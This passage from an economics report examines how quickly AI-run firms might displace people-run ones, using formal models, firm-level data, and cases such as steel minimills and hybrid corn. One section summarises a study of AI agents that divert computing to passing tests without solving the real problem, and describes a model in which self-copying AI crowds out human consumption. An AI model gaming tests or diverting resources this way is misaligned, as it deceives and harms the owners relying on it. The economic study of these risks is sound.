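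Most professionals meet only the first condition. If 100,000 clients need advice and each adviser has time for 1,000, then 99,000 must see someone other than the best adviser. An AI agent with enough computing power could see them all. Suppose its advice is worth $105 to each client and the best human adviser's is worth $100. If the human adviser's time costs $80 per client, the agent's owner can charge almost $85 and take the whole market. But if the next best adviser is another agent, whose advice is also worth $100 and which costs almost nothing to run, competition will push the best agent's price down to about $5. Its owner would still take nearly all the revenue, but the total would be much smaller.

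Buyers must also be able to tell which agent is better, and weaker agents must not be able to catch up through repeated attempts. Weaker agents often can catch up this way when answers are easy to check. If a customer has good tests for a piece of software, ten attempts by a cheap agent may be worth more than one by the best agent. Superstar markets therefore seem more likely for advice that clients can use only once and cannot easily verify.

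### When every firm rents the same agent

If every claims processor rents the same agent, their relative costs stay the same, so their market shares do too, even if all the claims handlers lose their jobs. Because the firms compete, they pass most of the saving on to customers.

Which human roles shrink depends on the agents' level of knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy in which every firm can use the same AI. Before the AI arrives, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable people. An AI with about as much knowledge as a routine worker takes over routine work and pushes some people into problem-solving. If the AI has as much knowledge as a problem-solver, workers take their hard problems to it, and the least knowledgeable problem-solvers move back to routine work.

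Giving everyone the same AI could therefore raise or lower the number of people who decide difficult cases. The most knowledgeable people benefit either way, since they can use cheap agents for routine work. If firms may use AI only as an adviser, the least knowledgeable people gain the most, but total output is lower. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing is abundant relative to human time, so expensive computing would slow these changes.

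### The layoff trap

People who lose their jobs also spend less, which hurts the firms that sell to them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask whether firms that foresee this would hold back. In their model, *N* identical firms each choose a fraction *α* of their tasks to automate. A person costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so each automated task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Every further task is harder to automate, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the sector's product. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction *η* of their lost income through new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces demand by

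*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

All firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automates the task bears only *ℓ*/*N* of it. Whatever its rivals do, it earns most by choosing

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms could make a binding agreement to maximise their combined profit, they would choose (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k* instead. In one example with seven firms, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their income. With *w* and *k* both equal to 1, each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although all would earn more if each automated 35 per cent.

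Even a small cost advantage can start this race. If AI costs 95 per task instead of 30 and a person costs 100, each automated task saves 5 and removes 35 of demand. With eight or more firms, each bears less than 5 of that loss, so they all automate. Without integration difficulties, they replace all their workers, and each firm's profit falls by 30 per task.

In this basic version, AI and people produce the same amount, so automating a task wins no market share. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then let AI produce *φ* units for every unit a person produces. With ten firms and a *φ* of 1.05, a firm that automates everything while its rivals automate nothing raises its share of output from 10 to 10.4 per cent. This prospect makes every firm automate more than it would for the cost saving alone, but since they all do it, each ends up with 10 per cent again. Customers' total spending depends on workers'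 incomes, so the extra output only lowers the price. People get more for their money, and the result does not imply that better AI makes society poorer overall.

The gains in share cancel because the firms are identical. The model covers a single period and doesn't include firms that adopt AI a year early or integrate it better. It shows how competing for market share can remove people from every firm without changing any firm's share, but real firms differ, and some would probably gain share at least for a while.

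The loss of demand also depends on some strong assumptions. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the sector's product. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this, the problem disappears only if owners spend at least *ℓ*/*s* of their profits there. That is half their profits in the example with seven firms, but an impossible seven times their profits with a 5 per cent cost advantage. Lower wages and the entry of new firms do not remove the problem, though with lower wages it takes more competitors to start it. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

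The effect on a whole economy is less clear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to get worse with several sectors, because layoffs in one reduce spending in all of them. But owners may spend or invest their profits in other sectors, and in a model of one sector that money is lost. The most distinctive sign of the trap would be profits falling during mass layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement had not yet been large enough for this to show.

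### Firm size and who works where

Firms of people do not grow without limit, partly because people can pass on only some of what they know and may shirk if nobody watches them. Hadfield and Koh argue that neither limit has to apply to AI agents, which could let firms grow larger and enter more industries. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turn this idea into a formal model. They distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which determines how well productivity holds up as a firm gets larger. In their main example, output per member is highest when a firm has

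*m* = 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1

members, where *y* is their average coordination. The best size is 6 if *y* is 0.75, 34 if it is 0.95 and 174 if it is 0.99. Above 1, there is no best size, and a larger firm always produces more per member. Competence does not appear in the formula. Agents that are twice as competent make a firm twice as productive without making it any larger.

When AI coordination is close to 1, a slight improvement can change the whole market. Below 1, a growing market gains more firms of limited size, each with a smaller share. Above 1, nearly all output comes from firms about as large as the market itself. Present systems seem to be well below 1. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the number of agents in a team raises its output by only 40 to 60 per cent, though this leaves out the value of finishing sooner.

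Some human firms can survive this concentration. In one scenario, a giant AI firm supplies a very large market, while human-only and mixed firms share a niche market that is too small for the giant to benefit from its scale. All the human specialists keep their jobs, but some of the people who coordinate them do not. If agents become much better at tasks but not at coordination, the coordinators earn more than the specialists. Much of management is coordination, so agents that work well together may threaten decision-making roles more than agents that excel at individual tasks do.

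People can also compete with agents by combining different strengths. In the example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in the two skills, which penalises weak spots. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 1.8, but a firm with one of each has 5. An agent that scores 3 at both skills, and costs as much and coordinates as well as the people do, would beat either of them alone but lose to the pair.

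Imas and colleagues also work out when people and agents will share a firm. People keep some jobs if an agent costs at least as much as the lowest wage people would accept, and if all-human or mixed teams can produce more per member than agents alone. For firms to be mixed in the model when an agent costs the same as that wage and all workers are alike, output per member must be concave in the human share of the firm and start to fall before the firm is all human.

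Firms mix people and agents when the two have complementary skills. If people score 2 on one task and 1 on another, agents score the reverse, and both coordinate equally well, a team of only people or only agents has a competence of 1.33. An even mix has 1.5, so every firm is half human. If people and agents have the same task skills but people coordinate much better, the curve bends upwards. Adding agents to a human team then mostly makes its coordination worse, so people and agents work in separate firms.

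People can remain in mixed firms even when agents are better at every task. In a version of the model that divides work into many tasks, they stay as long as

*p* + (*y*_H − *y*_M) ln(1 + *m*) > *w*/*r*,

where *p* is a person's output relative to an agent's at the task where people compare best, *y*_H and *y*_M are human and AI coordination, *m* is the best size for an all-AI firm, *w* is the lowest acceptable wage and *r* is the cost of an agent. In one example, people are half as productive as agents at everything and would work for 60 per cent of an agent's cost. Human coordination is 0.95. People stay until AI coordination reaches about 0.88, so the last of them leave before agents have caught up.

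In mixed firms of this kind, human employment falls gradually as agents improve, but it can collapse when the competition is between separate firms. In one simulation, all twelve specialists have jobs until AI coordination reaches about 0.85, and then none do. The collapse happens over a small increase in AI capability, but capability might improve slowly. The model also assumes that new firms can enter freely and that customers have no loyalty to their current supplier. If customers switched as slowly as those on OpenRouter, even this kind of displacement could take years.

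### Complements and substitutes

Firms that keep people involved might gain from the variety of their ideas. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates people doing creative work over many generations. Some use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, while others use it as a substitute that produces most of the work. In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person they can find. AI reduces the average error in learning but makes people's results more alike. In the main comparison, complement use cuts the error by 20 per cent and the spread of results by 5 per cent, while substitution cuts both by half.

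Suppose, for illustration, that the error without AI is 5 points and the spread is 1. The average substitute user then ends up 2.2 points below the person they learned from, and the average complement user 3.5 points below. But the best of 1,000 substitute users beats the old record by about 1.2 points, while the best of 1,000 complement users beats it by 3.1. The next generation learns from the new record-holder. In the simulation, the population that used AI as a complement overtook the other after 18 generations.

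When substitute users and complement users mix, they can all learn from the same record-holder. Substitute users therefore benefit from other people's variety and still do better on average. Because people copy whoever does better, complement use dies out, even though everyone would be more skilled in the long run if it survived. In repeated runs, complement use spread only when groups kept largely to themselves, with people learning from members of their own group about 90 per cent of the time.

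Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model has little empirical validation. The model also keeps the effects of AI fixed, although later systems might produce more varied work. If the result carries over to firms, a firm that keeps people as the main producers could win in the long run, but only if its staff do not switch to substitution first. Staff might switch because those who let AI do the work may look better at every annual review.

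### Agents with the wrong goal

Competition might remove firms whose AI agents pursue something other than the firm's profit. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines how far market prices restrain such agents. In the paper's model, each firm's agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the real problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own test score.

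If agents everywhere divert more capacity from useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms, such as a security incident that spreads between them. This risk lowers the profit agents expect from useful work without changing the value they place on test scores, so they have a reason to divert more. In one example, agents with identical goals may divert about 3 per cent or 87 per cent of capacity, depending on how much they expect others to divert.

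No firm loses market share in either outcome, because all firms are identical and have the same kind of agent. Pinter therefore shows that prices can limit the damage, but does not show that competition removes the firms responsible. Owners can pay for checks on their agents, but if all of them do, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit.

If firms did differ, competition would remove the worst cases much faster than the mild ones. In the same example, output is proportional to useful computing raised to the power 0.2. A firm whose agent diverts 3 per cent of its capacity produces 0.6 per cent less than an otherwise identical rival whose agent diverts none. With a responsiveness of 2, its market share would take about 180 years to fall from 50 to 10 per cent. If the agent diverted 87 per cent, the firm would lose a third of its output, and the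 same fall would take less than three years. Even then, a firm would gain no competitive advantage by reducing the shared risk, since its rivals would benefit just as much.

Selection could even favour AI that copies itself instead of making goods for people. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either consumer goods or copies of itself. If people cannot reliably distinguish ordinary machines from ones that multiply faster, the faster ones take over in every stable equilibrium. AI then produces only more AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

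## Firm-level data on how strongly markets reward productivity

If AI-run firms had a 5 per cent productivity edge, the time they would need to win half of a market would depend on responsiveness, the extra growth that higher productivity brings. Economists have estimated responsiveness from the accounts and census returns of many thousands of firms. These records predate AI agents, so they show only how more productive firms fared when people ran every firm.

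### Improvement within firms and shifts between them

An industry can become more productive because its firms improve or because the better firms gain share. Economists separate the two with a decomposition. If *s* is a firm's share of the industry and *π* is its productivity, the industry's average productivity changes from one year to the next by

Σ *s̄* Δ*π* + Σ Δ*s* *π̄*,

where Δ is the change and a bar marks the average of the two years. The first sum is the within component, which adds up the firms' own improvements. The second is the between component, which is positive if share moves towards the more productive firms.

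Suppose the people-run claims processor handles 100 claims per unit of input, the AI-run one handles 105, and each has half of the market. Over the next year both improve by 2 claims, and the AI-run firm's share rises to 52 per cent. The industry average rises by 2.1 claims, of which 2.0 come from the firms' own improvement (the within component) and 0.1 from the shift in market share (the between component). Selection contributes only about a twentieth of the industry's progress, but if the same gap in growth rates persisted, AI-run firms would go from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in less than 60 years. When productivity gaps are small, a small between component is therefore weak evidence that selection is slow.

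The within component also includes gains from adoption, so agents could replace people at every firm in the industry without adding anything to the between component.

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, applied the decomposition to 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US between 2000 and 2007. All the firms had at least 20 employees, and the US firms were publicly traded. Productivity differed greatly within industries. In the UK, for example, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average typically produced more than three times as much per worker as a firm one standard deviation below. But in the median industry the between component was only 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the US, 6 per cent in the UK and −1 per cent in Germany. A negative figure means employment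 shifted towards less productive firms.

The results followed no clear pattern by industry. In textiles, the between component was 57 per cent of productivity growth in France but negative in the other three countries. Selection also did not seem stronger in the UK and the US, where one might expect more competition.

These figures leave out new firms and closures, which Dosi and colleagues could not distinguish from gaps in the data. This omission may explain part of the contrast with American research. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Declining Business Dynamism* that a large fraction of productivity growth within industries comes from resources moving to more productive businesses.

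The decomposition would also need changing before anyone used it to track AI. Dosi and colleagues measured productivity as value added per employee and weighted each firm by its number of employees. If one of two equally large firms replaces 90 per cent of its employees with agents and produces as much as before, its output per worker rises tenfold, but its share of employment falls from 50 to 9 per cent. The between component becomes strongly negative, as if customers had left the more productive firm, although neither firm has lost any.

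### Productivity and sales

A more direct test is whether productive firms grow faster. Dosi and colleagues related each firm's sales growth to its productivity in the same year and the year before, and to its average productivity over the period. In the median industry, productivity explained 18 per cent of the variance in growth in France, 17 per cent in Germany and 14 per cent in both the UK and the US. Other lasting but unidentified differences between firms explained more.

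In 2010, Giulio Bottazzi and co-authors found an even weaker link among French and Italian manufacturers, with productivity explaining only 3 to 5 per cent of the variance. Their method compared each firm with its own average, so it left out any reward for being consistently more productive than other firms, which Dosi and colleagues included.

The reward for productivity can be large even when productivity explains little of the variance in growth, because growth is very noisy. The standard deviation of yearly sales growth averaged 29 percentage points in the American industries. If firms one standard deviation above average in productivity grew 9 points faster every year, productivity would still explain only about a tenth of the variance. Averaging growth and productivity over several years should cancel out much of the noise and increase the share that productivity explains. But when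 Dosi and colleagues did this, productivity explained only 10 to 14 per cent of the variance in the median industry.

In the yearly data, changes in a firm's productivity explained 12 to 18 per cent of the variance in sales growth in the median industry, while its productivity relative to rivals explained 2 per cent or less. The typical coefficients were about 0.2 for this year's productivity and −0.2 for last year's. These imply that a firm that becomes 5 per cent more productive and stays that way grows its sales about 1 per cent faster in the first year and no faster after that. With that gain, an AI-run firm with half of the market would rise to 50.25 per cent and stay there. This looks more like Melitz's model, in which an advantage raises a firm's share once, than like the replicator equation.

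Even the estimate of the one-off gain may be too high. A firm that happens to win a large order will sell more per employee that year, so higher sales can cause higher measured productivity. Dosi and colleagues expect this bias to make the link between productivity and sales look stronger than it is.

Selection seemed somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms in some countries. In the UK, productivity explained 16 per cent of the variance for firms with fewer than 250 employees and 9 per cent for larger ones. In Germany, the median share explained was higher for larger firms.

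### Productivity and hiring

Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, used about two million yearly observations of American manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010. They compared each plant's total factor productivity with its industry's average in the same year, then measured how much its employment grew over the following year, including closures. They controlled for size and treated plants of young firms (those less than five years old) separately.

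In high-tech manufacturing, a plant one standard deviation above its industry's mean productivity had an edge of 40 log points, making it about 1.5 times as productive as the average plant. The table shows how much faster such plants grew than average ones. Dividing that extra growth by 40 gives responsiveness, the extra growth per log point of productivity. The last column uses responsiveness to calculate the extra growth of a firm that gets 5 per cent more output from the same inputs, an edge of 4.9 log points.

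| High-tech plants | Extra growth per year | Responsiveness | Time from 1 to 50% of the market with a 5% edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young firms, 1980s | 13 points | 0.33 | 290 years |
| Young firms, 1990s | 16 points | 0.40 | 235 years |
| Young firms, 2000s | 9 points | 0.23 | 420 years |
| Mature firms, 1980s | 6 points | 0.15 | 630 years |
| Mature firms, 1990s | 5 points | 0.13 | 750 years |
| Mature firms, 2000s | 3 points | 0.08 | 1,250 years |

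At the young firms' rate for the 2000s, a firm with a 5 per cent edge grows only 1.1 percentage points faster a year, for which the log-odds formula gives roughly 420 years. In the rest of manufacturing, the extra growth of plants in young firms also fell, from 10 points in the 1980s to 6 in the 2000s.

An edge of this size would be very hard to detect in any one firm's results. Suppose an AI-run firm and a people-run firm start at the same size, the AI-run firm grows 1.1 points faster on average, and each firm's yearly growth has a standard deviation of 29 points. If good and bad years are independent, the AI-run firm has a 47 per cent chance of being the smaller firm after ten years.

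The journal version of the study, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), confirms that responsiveness weakened while productivity differences between businesses grew. Its online appendix has data up to 2013 and some higher estimates. For all manufacturing, one method gives a responsiveness of 0.44 for young firms and 0.31 for mature ones, minus a small decline each year. After thirty years, the figures would be 0.31 and 0.25. A 5 per cent edge would then take about 300 years in young firms and 370 in mature ones. The productivity measure behind these estimates includes strong demand as well as efficiency, which may partly explain why they are higher.

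European data covering 1997 to 2021 show a similar decline. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) covers firms with at least 20 employees in 19 countries. Responsiveness fell in most of the countries, though the fall was statistically clear in only about half. The estimates range from 0.01 to 0.15, compared with 0.08 for the US in the 2000s on a similar definition. Even a responsiveness of 0.15 implies that a small productivity advantage would take more than 600 years to produce the shift in market share.

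### Whether an AI advantage would take centuries

These estimates could greatly understate how fast AI agents would gain market share, because the productivity advantages in the data were partly temporary. In the 2018 study, a plant kept about 60 to 70 per cent of its edge from one year to the next, and the appendix uses 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, an edge halves in about three years, so an owner who expects this has little reason to build a larger plant. If owners discounted future profits by 4 per cent a year, a permanent edge would be worth almost six times as much as one that fades at this rate. As a rough calculation, if growth rose in proportion, the 420 years would become about 70 and the 1,250 years about 220.

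The estimates could also overstate how fast AI-run firms would gain share, since they assume that the growth gap never closes. Decker and colleagues compared plants of similar size, and a more productive plant may grow faster only because it is still smaller than its owner would like. In a simplified version of their model, without hiring costs, the most profitable size depends on productivity, and a firm grows only when its productivity changes. With the appendix's parameters, a firm that becomes 5 per cent more efficient grows by about 10 per cent and then stops. A group of AI-run firms with half of the market would end up with 52.5 per cent, and a group with 1 per cent would end up with 1.1 per cent. Dosi and colleagues' finding that growth follows changes in productivity fits this interpretation well. Under this interpretation, AI-run firms would keep gaining share only if their advantage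 kept widening.

Employment is a poor measure of growth for a firm that replaces staff with agents. Some manufacturers may likewise have responded to higher productivity by buying machines instead of hiring. Decker and colleagues checked this by looking at equipment investment. Among young high-tech firms, plants one standard deviation above mean productivity had an investment rate 8 percentage points higher than average plants in the 1990s, but only about 3 points higher after 2000. Investment, like hiring, had become less responsive to productivity. Outside high-tech, investment became more responsive in the 1990s and stayed that way, so machines may have replaced some hiring there.

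The growth rates also cover only existing plants, but a new technology can gain share through new ones, as happened in steel and retail. Suppose AI-run firms grow 1.1 points faster than people-run firms, and start-ups add another 10 per cent to the AI-run group's output every year. The group would go from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in just over 40 years, mostly because of the start-ups. The rate at which people start AI-run firms could therefore matter more than how quickly customers leave people-run firms.

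The calibrated estimate of centuries is therefore most useful for one narrow process, in which existing firms with a small advantage slowly take business from existing rivals. It is of little use for start-ups, and even less for predicting how quickly firms run by people will adopt agents themselves.

### Why productive firms do not grow faster

Productivity is only one of the things that make a firm profitable, and strong demand can make up for low productivity. An insurer may keep a slightly more expensive claims processor because the processor is polite to policyholders or because their computer systems already work together.

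Many firms that statisticians put in the same industry hardly compete with each other. Dosi and colleagues point out that a Fiat 500 does not compete with an Audi A4, and neither competes with a Ferrari. Differences in productivity between the three makers are therefore a poor guide to which will gain customers. A maker that becomes more productive should still do better against its closest rivals, which could explain why changes in productivity predict growth better than levels do. This is a conjecture, and testing it would take much more detailed data on products. If it is right, an AI-run firm with a 5 per cent productivity advantage could do well against close competitors even where industry-wide data show no reward for productivity.

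Firms may also find it costly to change size, because they have to recruit and train people when they grow and may have to pay severance when they shrink. Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis (2024), in *Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level*, fitted a model of these decisions to American manufacturing plants in the 1980s and the 2000s. Between those decades, the share of employment at plants whose workforce changed by less than 2.5 per cent in a year rose from 20 to 24 per cent. Higher adjustment costs explained most of the fall in plants' responsiveness, and changes in market power explained very little.

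Biondi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion for German manufacturing. They found that adjustment costs and other labour market frictions probably did not cause the decline and may even have worked against it. When German firms became more productive, they increasingly raised their markups (the gap between price and cost) instead of expanding. They also moved further towards production methods that need less labour.

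The disagreement affects how quickly AI agents could gain market share. If the cost of hiring and firing holds productive firms back, a firm that grows by renting more computing avoids much of that cost and could grow faster than these data suggest. If productive firms prefer to keep their prices up and take higher profits, cheap computing does not change that. An AI-run claims processor with costs of 95 might keep charging the same as its rivals and gain no customers. The American and German results could both be right for their own countries, in which case the same agent would spread through selection at different speeds in each.

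Suppliers and customers can also protect weak firms. In *Replicator Dynamics in Value Chains* (2019), Uwe Cantner, Ivan Savin and Simone Vannuccini modelled competition between chains of firms that supply one another. In their model, an inefficient firm can grow because its partners are very efficient, while an efficient firm with weak partners can lose share. For example, a claims processor run by people might expand for years because its main client is a fast-growing insurer. This protection weakens once firms can change partners, because efficient firms tend to pair up. The model shows that such protection is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

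### Employers who pay for a preference

Some owners may keep human decision-makers even when agents would do the job more cheaply. Gary Becker analyzed a similar choice in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), which treats prejudice as a preference that employers pay for. An employer with a discrimination coefficient *d* acts as if workers from a disliked group cost *w*(1 + *d*) when their wage is *w*, and so turns down good workers who would have cost less. Competitors without the prejudice have lower costs, and if competition is strong enough, they should eventually take over the market.

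Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske tested the prediction on American manufacturing plants in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (2002). Among plants with a lot of market power, those that employed more women were more profitable, which suggests that employers paid women less than their work was worth. The pattern did not appear among plants with little market power, which fits Becker's idea that competition makes discrimination hard to sustain. But Hellerstein and her co-authors found little evidence that discriminating employers with market power grew more slowly over five years, or that less prejudiced owners bought them out.

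Devah Pager found a stronger penalty in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (2016). She followed up employers from a 2004 experiment in which matched applicants of different races applied for entry-level jobs in New York City with equivalent CVs. Six years later, 36 per cent of the employers that had discriminated were out of business, compared with 17 per cent of the others. If this difference in survival continued, and new firms of each kind opened in proportion to the survivors, discriminating employers would fall from half of all firms to a tenth in about 50 years.

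That is much faster than we would expect from the growth data for a 5 per cent advantage, but Pager's sample was small and the period included a severe recession. Employers that discriminate may also be badly run in other ways, so we cannot tell from the closures how much of the penalty came from the preference itself.

How long an owner can afford to keep human decision-makers depends on the firm's profit margin as well as on their extra cost. Suppose decision-makers account for a tenth of a firm's costs and agents would do their work for half the price. Keeping people then costs the firm about 5 per cent more than using agents. If its profit margin is 8 per cent and its rivals use agents to cut their prices by 5 per cent, it can match them and still make about 3 per cent. An owner who cares enough about human judgement could continue like this for decades. But if better agents later let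 rivals cut prices by 10 per cent, the firm would lose money on every sale by matching them, so keeping people could become unaffordable within a few years. Becker's theory of discrimination usually assumes that the two groups of workers are equally productive, so it does not cover an advantage that keeps growing.

It also matters whose preference it is. Becker distinguished prejudiced employers from prejudiced customers, who can keep discrimination profitable by paying for it themselves. If patients will pay more to have a human doctor make the final decision, a clinic that provides one does not lose out to rivals. The law could have a similar effect. Although bans on discrimination add to the cost of prejudice, a rule requiring every insurer to have a person decide disputed claims would impose the same cost on all of them, so none would gain market share by using an agent instead.

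## Historical cases of firms and technologies losing share

At the growth rates economists have measured in individual plants, a producer with a 5 per cent productivity advantage would take centuries to win most of a market. Yet more productive producers have taken over some industries within a working lifetime. In American steel they did so with an advantage of about 7.5 per cent, while in American retailing a much larger advantage shifted market share far more slowly.

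### Minimills and integrated mills

An integrated mill turns iron ore and coke into pig iron in a blast furnace, then refines the pig iron into steel. A minimill melts scrap in an electric arc furnace and can be efficient at a much smaller size. The average minimill shipped $153 million of steel a year, compared with $647 million for the average integrated mill. The first commercial-scale minimill started up in the late 1950s.

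*Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) used census records to follow American steel mills from 1963 to 2002. Minimills' total factor productivity was on average 7.5 per cent higher than integrated mills'. Without a correction for output prices, the gap was only 3.8 per cent, because integrated mills made more of the expensive products and their revenue made them look more productive than they were. Better-run companies do not explain the gap, which was 8.4 per cent between mills owned by the same company in the same year.

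Minimills started with low-quality products such as hot-rolled bar, which builders use to reinforce concrete. They made 24 per cent of American hot-rolled bar in 1977, 40 per cent in 1982, 68 per cent in 1997 and 81 per cent in 2002. The log-odds of their share rose by 2.6 over those 25 years, a displacement rate of 0.10 a year. The rate was 0.15 a year from 1977 to 1982, 0.08 from 1982 to 1997, and 0.14 from 1997 to 2002.

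Steel sheet, which carmakers need, must be of higher quality. Minimills could not make it until innovations in the mid-1980s let them produce some types, and in 1997 they still had only about 15 per cent of the hot-rolled sheet market. Their cost advantage helped them little here until their product was good enough for customers.

An integrated steel mill cannot become a minimill, so the new technology could spread only if some mills opened and others shrank or closed. Mills that opened between 1982 and 1992 had 20 per cent of the market, and those that closed had 18 per cent. Most of the new mills were minimills, and most of those that closed were integrated mills. The old technology could lose share faster than the old companies, because a company could own both kinds of mill. About 9 per cent of companies did, and they produced 43 per cent of the industry's output.

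Most of the integrated mills that closed were inefficient and made bar. A mill that made only sheet in 1963 had a 31 per cent higher probability of surviving to 2002 than one that made only bar. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found a similar effect among integrated mills alone, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 78 of them.

By 2002 the remaining integrated mills were on average as productive as the minimills that had recently taken most of the bar market. The integrated mills' productivity had risen by 24 per cent since 1963, compared with 10 per cent for minimills. Less than half of the integrated mills' rise came from improvements inside the mills, and the rest came from weak mills closing and stronger ones taking a larger share of the output. Similarly, the last people-run firms in a market might be as productive as their AI-run rivals because the weaker people-run firms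 had already closed.

The 7.5 per cent figure probably understates minimills' cost advantage when they were growing fastest. Integrated mills used more energy-intensive inputs, and after the oil shocks of the 1970s they paid almost 20 per cent more for their inputs than minimills did. Materials made up about half the value of integrated mills' shipments, so the higher prices would have added roughly 10 per cent to their costs. A displacement rate of 0.10 implies a responsiveness of 1.4 if the advantage was 7.5 per cent, which is several times higher than the estimates from plant-level data, and 0.6 if the advantage was 17 per cent, which includes the difference in input prices.

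Minimills did not keep most of the benefit of their higher productivity. As more of them competed for the same customers, their prices fell from about 80 per cent above marginal cost in 1963 to about 10 per cent above it in 2002. Employment in the steel industry fell from 500,000 to 100,000 between 1960 and 2000. Almost all of the lost jobs were at integrated mills, although these still had about half of the market in 2000.

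### Why retail chains grew more slowly

Single-shop firms' share of American retail sales and employment fell from half in 1977 to a third in 2007. Decker and colleagues attribute almost all of this decline to the rise of large national chains, whose stores are about 30 log points (about 35 per cent) more productive than single-shop firms. The displacement rate was only 0.02 a year.

Single-shop firms had been losing share at much the same speed for decades. According to Jarmin, Klimek and Miranda (2009), their share of sales was 70.4 per cent in 1948, 60.2 per cent in 1967 and 39 per cent in 1997. The displacement rate was 0.024 a year from 1948 to 1967 and 0.029 a year from 1967 to 1997.

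The productivity advantage in retailing was four times as large as in steel, but market share moved less than a quarter as fast. One likely reason is that steel bars from two mills are almost interchangeable, so a builder has little reason to pay more for either, while shops differ in their stock, their service and especially their location. A chain can take customers from a corner shop only after opening a store nearby, and it has to do this in every town.

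New competitors also affected retail and steel differently. Single-shop firms open and close about 15 times as often as chain stores. When one fails, another may well take over the premises, so the chains gain nothing. In steel, however, few companies built new integrated mills to replace those that closed. The steel industry was also shrinking in the early 1980s, which made it harder for weak mills to survive.

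Minimills could also pay for their own growth more easily, because they needed less capital than integrated mills and their rate of return on it was 18 per cent higher. The advantage of retail chains may be smaller than it looks, because outside manufacturing economists can usually measure only output per worker. If the figure of 30 log points measures output per worker, part of it reflects the chains' spending on warehouses and computer systems.

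We can't tell from two industries how much each of these differences contributed. But comparing them suggests that an AI-run firm would gain share faster in work such as claims processing, where customers care little about who does it or where, than in a local service that people choose for its staff.

### The substitution curve

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed that when one technology replaces another, the new technology's share follows an S-shaped curve on which its log-odds rise by the same amount every year. The replicator equation produces the same curve. Fisher and Pry found that it fitted data on a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well.

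Forecasters like the curve because two early observations are enough to draw all of it. If a technology has 2 per cent of a market one year and 5 per cent three years later, the curve reaches 50 per cent about nine years after that. But small errors in the early figures can change the forecast greatly. If the first figure should have been 3 per cent, reaching 50 per cent would take almost 17 years instead. The curve also assumes that the replacement will eventually be complete, and it does not explain why the replacement happens at the speed it does.

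### Hybrid corn

Crossing inbred lines of corn produces more vigorous hybrid plants, but farmers have to buy new seed every year because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields much less. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted S-shaped curves to the adoption of hybrids in American states and farming districts. Each curve had an origin, a slope and a ceiling, the share of land that hybrids would eventually cover. The slope is the displacement rate, except that it measures progress towards the ceiling instead of 100 per cent.

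In Iowa, hybrid corn went from 0.7 per cent of corn acreage in 1933 to 99.5 per cent in 1943, a displacement rate of about 1.0 a year. Nationally, it went from 0.1 per cent in 1933 to 96.3 per cent in 1960, or 0.38 a year. The national rate was lower partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. A national average can therefore rise slowly even if each region switches quickly once it starts. If AI agents need separate development for each type of work, their share of all work could rise slowly for the same reason.

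*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrid corn yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn. This percentage varied little between regions, but the speed of adoption varied a lot. Griliches explained much of the variation by how many extra bushels farmers got per acre and how many acres of corn they grew. An extra 15 per cent is 9 bushels on an acre that normally yields 60, but only 3 on one that yields 20. The farmer with the better land earns more from the same effort of learning about the new seed, and can see the difference sooner.

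Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes that the first farmers to adopt hybrid corn had good economic reasons to do so. In field trials across Iowa between 1926 and 1933, hybrids yielded only about 9 per cent more on average, and 7 per cent more in the district that adopted them first, which meant four to six extra bushels an acre at best. Hybrid seed cost about $3 an acre and corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in the early 1930s, so a farmer needed about nine extra bushels an acre to break even.

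Sutch attributes much of the early adoption of hybrid corn to marketing. Henry Wallace had founded the leading hybrid seed company, and he promoted hybrids as US Secretary of Agriculture while he still had a financial interest in the company. It also gave farmers free seed for half their land in return for half the extra crop. Hybrids then did far better than ordinary corn in the droughts of 1934 and 1936. Many farmers switched in 1937, and the seed companies used the revenue to breed better hybrids.

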